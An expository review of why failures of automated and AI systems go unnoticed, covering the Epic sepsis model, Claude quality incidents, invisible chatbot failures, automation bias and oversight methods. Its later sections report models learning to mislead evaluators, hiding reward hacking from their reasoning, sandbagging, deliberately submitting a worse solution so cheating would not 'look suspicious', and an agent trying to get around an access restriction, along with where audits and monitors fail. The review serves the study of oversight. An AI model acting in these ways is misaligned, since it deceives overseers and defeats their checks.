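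Staff could easily see the software's false alarms, because they went to the bedside and found a patient without sepsis. Missed cases were harder to see because the software gave no alert, just as it gave none for a healthy patient. If staff later diagnosed sepsis, they might not think to check the earlier score.

Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee overseeing machine learning in its hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the hospitals had a licence for Epic's sepsis prediction model, but nobody had independently tested it. Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test in 2021. They took 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and used patient records to identify the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. They compared these with the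 scores the model had given before staff intervened.

At the alert threshold the Michigan team used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so its recall (called sensitivity in medicine) was 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Results elsewhere have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

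Not every miss led to harm, because staff gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed. Neither the model nor the staff caught the other 680 or so in time. The model did flag another 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so it caught about 21% of the patients whose treatment was late, compared with about 39% of those whom staff treated promptly. Some alerts may have prompted staff to act, which would explain part of the gap, but the model still seems to have been least useful for the patients who most needed help.

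University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's figures looked better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that test by recognising patients whom staff already suspected had sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients. Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, and that another hospital group had seen fewer sepsis deaths with the model. But a low threshold can't explain the cases the model missed, because raising it would have caused more misses.

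Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to find 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

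Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, took a more cautious approach at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They ran the new version in a silent trial for almost six months, without showing clinicians the scores, which let them find its weaknesses before anyone relied on it. Its area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

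The repaired version has spread slowly. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the old one. Their own study could also miss some of the model's errors. They counted sepsis only if staff eventually took cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody ever recognised would count as healthy. If the model also missed that patient's sepsis, the study would record a correct result.

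### Complaints about Claude

Users of language models sometimes complain that a model has got worse, and companies have to work out whether it has. Anthropic has twice investigated such complaints about its model, Claude, and found faults that its own tests had missed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, and the other interfered with how the software chose the next word. On 29 August, a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

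Users had started complaining in early August. Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. The reports were also contradictory. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others got none.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to reproduce the faults. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 had hidden one of the faults. They removed it the following August, thinking they had fixed the cause, and a deeper problem appeared.

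Anthropic began correcting the faults on 2 September, and the routing fix had reached all its own platforms by 16 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, although the routing fix was still being rolled out to customers who used Claude through Amazon. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service.

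Six months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
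- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Testing failed to prevent each problem for a different reason. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable and much faster, and the company considered this a good tradeoff until users objected. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, where many staff were not using the same version as the public. Weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to be brief, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

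Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, observed that two months of complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". As with GPT-4o's flattery, users noticed problems that the company's tests had missed. People who use a tool every day can compare it with how it worked last week, and programmers soon find out whether code runs.

Anthropic published these accounts because it had found faults, and neither shows how often similar complaints turn out to be unfounded, so they do not show that users are usually right. The 2025 faults were in the servers and the later ones were in the product built around the model, so the accounts also do not show that the tests promised in 2025 failed. However, tests designed after one kind of fault may be little help in detecting another.

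### Silent failures in a running agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant performs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily summaries for its owner. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, despite 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

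In one incident, a bug caused an assistant to save error messages in place of summaries of its notes. A language model read the messages and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the assistant delivered as a routine digest. Ordinary software might have shown the owner an error code or a blank page, but the language model turned the error messages into a readable report.

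The 60-day failure affected backups to an external drive. The computer's security settings blocked both the backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the real one in the operating system's log.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something looked wrong. Wu then found that the automated audit could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance, and would have given partial warning of two. Twelve involved a kind of problem the audit had never covered. After Wu added new checks, the audit could block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

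Wu found that 67 of the checks had never worked. They had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the check meant to catch it did nothing. Planting failures can therefore reveal that a monitor is broken, as well as measure the recall of a working one.

These figures describe one system with an unusually attentive owner. The 70% is approximate and excludes problems that tests caught before they became silent failures. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, and no one independently checked their classifications. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious failures, but it can't show how common this is.

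### The cases compared

| Case | Error began | First to notice | Why nobody corrected it sooner | What established it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS: false accusations | 2013 | Accused claimants | Poor explanations, too little checking by staff | State audit and case reviews, 2016–17 | Many findings reversed |
| MiDAS: low penalties | Unclear | Auditors | Claimants gained from the error | Later state audit | Plan to replace the software |
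| Robodebt | 2015 | Officials before launch, then recipients | Officials withheld legal advice | Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 | Debts cancelled in 2020 |
| Horizon | 1999 onwards | Sub-postmasters | Post Office and courts trusted the software | High Court ruling, 2019 | Convictions quashed |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 2018 | Outside researchers | Misses caused no alert, and Epic's test used another definition | Comparison with patient records, 2021 | New version in 2022, old one still in use in 2025 |
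| Claude, 2025 | 5 August | Users | Complaints looked like normal variation, tests looked fine | Anthropic's investigation | Fixes from 2 September |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March | Users | Staff could not at first reproduce the problems | Anthropic's investigation | Last change reversed on 20 April |
| Wu's assistant | Spring 2026 | Usually a person reading the output | Tests and checks passed | Investigation of each incident | Fixes and new checks |

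The Claude faults lasted days or weeks and the errors in government and the Post Office lasted years, but this doesn't show that AI failures are easier to correct. Anthropic could change its own software once it accepted that something was wrong, and it had a commercial reason to keep its users happy. To correct its error, the Australian government had to admit that it had taken money unlawfully. A welfare agency using a language model to assess claims would have the same reasons as the government to resist complaints, and it might find the model's mistakes harder to explain than an average over 26 fortnights.

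### The delays that are missing

The table includes only failures that someone eventually noticed, so its delays understate how long hidden failures last in general. Wu acknowledges that failures still unnoticed at the end of the study are missing. The assistant had been in continuous use only since early March 2026, so by 2 June no failure in it could have gone unnoticed for much more than three months, and a 60-day delay is long by that standard.

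Suppose an AI system develops 100 hidden failures a year, spread evenly over time. Half are discovered after one month and half after ten years. An investigator who looks at the system at the end of its first year will find about 46 failures, all with a delay of one month, and will miss the 50 slow ones and about four that began in the last month. The true average delay is about five years. Studying more systems of the same age would make the one-month estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to five years.

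Failures that nobody has noticed probably differ in kind from the known ones. It took 20 years to establish Horizon's errors in court, even though sub-postmasters knew they had not taken the money and kept saying so. If Horizon had made small errors in the sub-postmasters' favour, few would have had a reason to complain, and the errors might never have reached a court.

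## Studies of whether users and auditors notice failures

Researchers have studied failures that never become case histories by searching ordinary conversations for problems that users did not mention. They have also given people work containing known errors and counted how many went unnoticed.

### Invisible failures in ChatGPT conversations

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to the chatbot in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed explicit or adversarial ones and those in which ChatGPT had immediately refused, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

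They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for instance by correcting ChatGPT, repeating the request or getting annoyed. It was invisible if the user gave no such sign. A mixed conversation had failures of both kinds. In all, 62,557 conversations contained a failure:

| | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

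Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for complaints and other overt signs would catch 12% of failures. But it could flag up to 21%, still a minority, because users also complained about something in the mixed conversations.

AI models did the labelling, since a person might need extensive research to check even one conversation about complex code. Potts and Sudhof first read a sample themselves to work out the main types of failure. They then had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, label 1,000 conversations, compare their disagreements and refine the instructions. The final method had two stages:

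1. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each conversation and tagged it with any of 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user.
2. Opus 4.6 received a short report of these tags, without the conversation, and decided whether there was a failure, whether it was visible and what type it was.

The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops with the user's goal apparently unmet. In a "silent mismatch", ChatGPT gives a plausible answer to a question that the user did not quite ask. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Each of these was more common than visible failures. Rarer types included conversations that repeated themselves without making progress and ones in which ChatGPT contradicted itself without saying so. Only 10 conversations had a failure that fitted none of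 the specific types.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts who can check the result, as Claude Code users did. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing.

### What a user's silence means

About 63% of the conversations consisted of one question and one reply. Almost any failure in these conversations would count as invisible, because the user sent no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%.

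Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures were invisible, but this figure may reflect how short the conversations were more than how observant the users were. If 63% of failures happened in single-turn conversations, and all of those counted as invisible along with half of the rest, the invisible share would be 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 82%.

Nobody asked the users what they had noticed. Someone who left after a wrong answer may have believed it, or may have spotted the mistake and gone to a search engine. Some may have got what they wanted. An invisible failure in this study is therefore not always a hidden failure, meaning one the user does not notice. A company that waits for complaints receives none whether or not the user noticed, but a user who spotted the mistake is much less likely to act on the wrong answer.

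The labels are also less certain than they look. With the two-stage method, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of decisions about failures in a test sample of 10,000 conversations. But both read the same report of tags, so a wrong tag could lead them to the same wrong decision. When they judged walkaways directly from the conversations, they agreed only 49% of the time. Their agreement on the tags, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for cases where the AI assumed something about the request without saying so.

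Both authors list an affiliation with Bigspin AI, which sells this kind of analysis and benefits if ordinary monitoring looks inadequate. They have published their data and code, so other researchers can check the labels by hand.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether the results still applied to newer models. They had two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) answer 2,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user received the new answers.

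The fall in the failure rate is more informative. If it is accurate, the newer models produced fewer than 100 invisible failures per 1,000 answers, whereas the original ones produced up to 417. However, in the re-run Opus 4.6 was labelling its own answers and those of similar models. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the original labelling may have worked partly because the labellers were much more capable than the models they judged. The labellers no longer had that advantage, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

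### Doctors checking AI advice

When experimenters plant an error, they know the answer is wrong and can see how each participant responds to it. Many of the recent studies that use this method have tested doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

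| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These percentages don't apply directly to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. A more accurate product would give radiologists fewer errors to catch, but they might also trust it more and check it less.

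Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors had a mean diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

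If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the score on those cases fell by about 23 points, to roughly 62%. The doctors therefore seem to have resisted many of the errors, though far from all. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice, not whether doctors do better with ChatGPT than without it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice made them much more accurate, and wrong advice made them less accurate. The review also reports that adding explanations to AI recommendations does not reliably help people reject wrong ones, and sometimes makes people trust them more.

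Doctors can also miss errors in text an AI has drafted for them. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 invented patient messages with AI-written replies. Four replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

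About 75% of the doctors in that study considered the drafts safe. A hospital that judged the system by asking its doctors would therefore have received mostly positive feedback. Patients might have caught some of the errors, but many would not know enough medicine to do so.

### When checking works

People sometimes catch most of the errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of these notes can often compare them with what someone said, whereas the radiologists had no separate record of the right answer.

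The review adds that omissions can be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a 2025 study, examined 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited the drafts, and all but the least experienced removed the invention. The omissions may have mattered less, since the same doctors left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases when they wrote notes by hand.

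The numbers are small, and one invented splint cannot establish how often doctors catch invented details. But the doctors had a good chance of noticing this one, because a splint is easy to check for. A wrong start date for a symptom would be harder for a reviewer to notice.

### Checking code

Programmers can catch many mistakes in AI-written code by running it, but a program with a security hole may run normally until someone attacks it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. It also cites research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers tend to skip critical review of AI-written code and to rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

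Many developers now use AI to review code as well. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI review on sets of five short functions, each containing one planted bug. In the first set, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the rule for leap years wrong, and Claude found all five every time. In the second set, the bugs broke conventions of particular professions. For example, an aircraft should go in for maintenance when it reaches a limit on either flying hours or flights, but one function waited until it had reached both.

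Four AI reviewers from three model families found anywhere from none to all of the bugs of this second kind, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Five functions are too few to estimate recall reliably. However, the explanation probably applies to human reviewers too. A reader who does not know the maintenance rule has nothing to compare the code with, however carefully they read it.

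### Training that made errors harder to notice

Researchers chose the errors in these experiments, but Wentworth argued that training on human approval would itself favour errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models of the time, one for answering questions and one for programming.

For the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model to get high scores from a program that predicted human approval. They trained one version of this program on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

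Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to do the same for programming. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this substitute and an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts.

Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the first model's answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. They earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Their judgements were wrong this often:

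| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, approval learned from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, approval learned from similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the version with the largest effect on errors, evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41% before the training and more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

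The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. This is direct evidence for the stronger form of Wentworth's claim, that training can create hidden failures.

The study does not show how large the effect is in current products. Today's models are far more capable than the two it tested, and their developers use many kinds of training at once. People would probably have caught more errors if they had been given an hour to read the passage, but many chatbot users spend less than three minutes on an answer.

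### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A model can also learn to leave its failures out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The failure was reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's reasoning as well as in its solutions.

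Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and the 26% increase was a rise in their number, silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459 by the end. A developer who tracked only the hacking words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

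Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first. Even after the penalty, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

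*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is progress if testers catch as large a share of the cheating as before. They can be more confident that they do if they compare the finished work with the task instead of relying on what the model wrote about it.

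### Models that follow the grader

A model can also behave well in training for a reason that will not hold later. In training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about their intentions acts exactly like one that only pursues the score, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

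1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to break an explicit promise in order to finish.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke it. A large gap meant that the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

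They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents. It became honest mostly when it learned that the grader would reward honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour could disappear if it thought nobody was grading.

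Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 programming tests that used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left the grader out, the gap changed comparatively little during training, so the model had apparently become more obedient only to the grader.

These results come from unfinished versions of o3 that the researchers had deliberately given false beliefs. We can't infer from them how often a released model acts this way, because safety training might reduce the tendency. It might also just teach the model what graders reward in safety tests. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that recognised the experiment as a test and chose whatever they thought the evaluators wanted.

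They also cite Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who looked only at the score would have seen a fairly good result and no sign of cheating.

### Auditors looking for a planted flaw

Professional auditors have more time and better tools than a chatbot's users, and they have a reason to be suspicious. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested what auditors could find. They trained a model to secretly do whatever supposedly earned high scores from the programs that rate AI answers, whether or not it helped the user.

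To plant this aim, Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents describing dozens of supposed biases in these scoring programs, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit the biases, including some it had read about but never practised exploiting. They then trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

Four teams investigated a model with a hidden aim, without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find it. Since only one team worked this way, its failure could have been bad luck. The three successful teams all had both weights and data, so the contest alone does not show which mattered more.

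Outside auditors of commercial models often have little more access than the fourth team had. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it contained documents that described the biases outright. Training data may contain no such description of a flaw that arises by accident.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents so that researchers could repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave an agent the same model to investigate, and the agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. If a single audit by such an agent found no hidden aim, that would be weak evidence that the model had none.

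A single planted flaw may be unusually easy or hard to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a particular country. Direct questioning does not readily reveal the behaviour in any of them. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did little to help an AI agent identify the hidden behaviour, because the agent also had to choose when to use them and interpret the results.

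The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour also greatly affected how easily agents found it. Agents had more success when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than from examples of it. Further training the model not to confess made the search even harder. Marks and colleagues used documents for part of their training, so their contest may have been easier than a search for the same aim learned only from examples.

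Auditors in most of these experiments also knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by mixing flawed models with normal ones. One team produced five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, as a model might to hide a dangerous ability. A second team could not reliably identify which ones were doing this. Behavioural tests failed when a strong model convincingly imitated a weak one, and methods that examined the models' internals raised false alarms.

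Additional training worked better. A single example of a correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of the models that were holding back. But the training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

Wen and colleagues compared how well a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, detected a planted flaw and one that had developed during training. Other researchers had developed the method to detect a planted flaw, in a model trained to write faulty code whenever it saw a certain trigger. The probe distinguished faulty from normal output almost perfectly in that case, with an area under the curve of 0.993. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that Wen and colleagues' own models had learned to give.

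## Monitoring methods that look for failures

An auditor can spend days investigating one model, but a company that runs a popular AI product has to look for failures among millions of outputs a day, often without knowing what kind of failure to look for. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the degree that people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

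### Random audits against a correct answer

In a random audit, a company picks outputs at random, including ones nobody complained about. Someone uses an independent source to work out the correct answer for each and compares it with the system's output.

Suppose a program summarises 10,000 medical records a week, and a pharmacist checks 400 randomly chosen summaries against the original records. If 12 of them leave out a drug, the estimated failure rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 5.2%. That is between 170 and 520 faulty summaries a week, even if no doctor has ever reported one. At 15 minutes per summary, the audit takes 100 hours.

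The 2026 studies of Epic's revised sepsis model worked in much the same way. When the correct answer depends on expert judgement, the auditor should decide on it before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise the auditor may just accept the AI's answer, as most of the radiologists did when they saw wrong suggestions about mammograms.

An audit can also apply the wrong standard, as the Ombudsman's did with Robodebt, or rely on records that omit the same failures that the system misses.

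Random audits are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day and ten go badly wrong. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts a day will find a bad one about once every 100 days.

### Statistical tests for change

Sometimes nobody can supply the correct answer in time. A bank finds out whether a borrower will repay only months or years after making the loan, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It can still test whether the system's inputs or outputs have changed. It records simple statistics, such as the share of applications approved, from a period when the system seemed to work, and compares each new week with that period. Staff then investigate any difference too large to be chance.

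Suppose a lending program normally approves 60% of applicants and handles 2,000 applications a week. By chance alone, the weekly approval rate varies with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If an update cuts approvals to 55%, the drop is more than four standard errors, and the bank will almost certainly get an alert in the first week. If the update instead affects only a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the standard error for that group is about 3.5 points, so a five-point drop in its weekly rate looks like ordinary variation. The bank would have to track that group separately, and would need more than four weeks of applications before the drop reached three standard errors.

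These tests are easy to run because the company already has the data, but they can produce many false alarms. A company that tests 100 unrelated features each week at the usual 5% significance level will get about five alerts a week even when nothing has changed. A stricter level of 0.1% reduces this to about one alert every ten weeks, but small changes then take longer to detect.

In August 2025, one fault caused Claude to put Thai and Chinese characters in English answers. A daily count of those characters would probably have revealed the fault quickly, if someone had thought to count them. This method would not have suited another fault from that month, a routing error, because it produced no such obvious sign in the answers.

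Dai and colleagues describe a less specific tool, Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations within a batch and uses Claude to label each group, so that staff can discover unexpected uses. Public descriptions of Clio cover only fixed batches, so Dai and colleagues could not tell whether it can identify trends over time.

A test for change can't find a failure that was there from the start. If the lending program was already unfair during the reference period, the unfairness is part of the baseline. The test can also detect changes that aren't failures. For example, a recession would change the applications a bank receives even if its program worked perfectly.

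### Test questions on the live service

A company can regularly test its live system with questions that have known answers and compare each score with earlier ones. The questions need to go through the same servers as customers' requests, with the same standing instructions, or the company will miss faults that only customers encounter. Anthropic promised tests of this kind after its 2025 investigation.

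Detecting a small decline takes a large number of questions. Suppose the 3% drop that Anthropic found after telling Claude to be brief was a fall from 80% of answers correct to 77%. A company that asked 200 questions before the change and a different 200 after it would have only about an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have an 80% chance of finding one, it would need about 2,900 questions each time. It would need fewer if it asked the same questions both times, because the two sets would be equally difficult.

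Even 2,900 questions would have been far too few to detect the routing error in its early days. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and all of those got wrong answers, a score of 80% would fall by about 0.6 points. Detecting a drop that small reliably would take about 62,000 questions per test. Checking which servers had handled which requests would have been much less work.

The questions cover only the kinds of failure someone thought of. They also become less useful if they leak into a model's training data, or if the model recognises them as a test. The tests can also break, as some of Wu's did, so a company should occasionally introduce a fault on purpose to see whether the score falls.

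### AI monitors that read transcripts

AI monitors examine a system's behavior in real use, so they can find failures that no prepared question would have provoked. Sidhu and colleagues describe how companies arrange monitors in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, and slower programs that use more computing power examine whatever the filters flag. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for problems that the fast filters may be unable to detect.

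OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The bottom layer is a set of activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The layers above it are an AI model that reviews the agent's work, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find.

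A live monitor can block an action before it does harm, but it has to decide quickly from an unfinished transcript. A monitor that reads the transcript afterwards can consider the whole run, but may be too late to prevent the harm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its tests, and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

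IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives figures for an earlier OpenAI monitor, which had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the conversation ending. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke failures. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity.

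One alert concerned an agent that received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied. The alert led OpenAI to find that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds, and it changed them. Monitoring then helped show that similar incidents had become less frequent but had not stopped.

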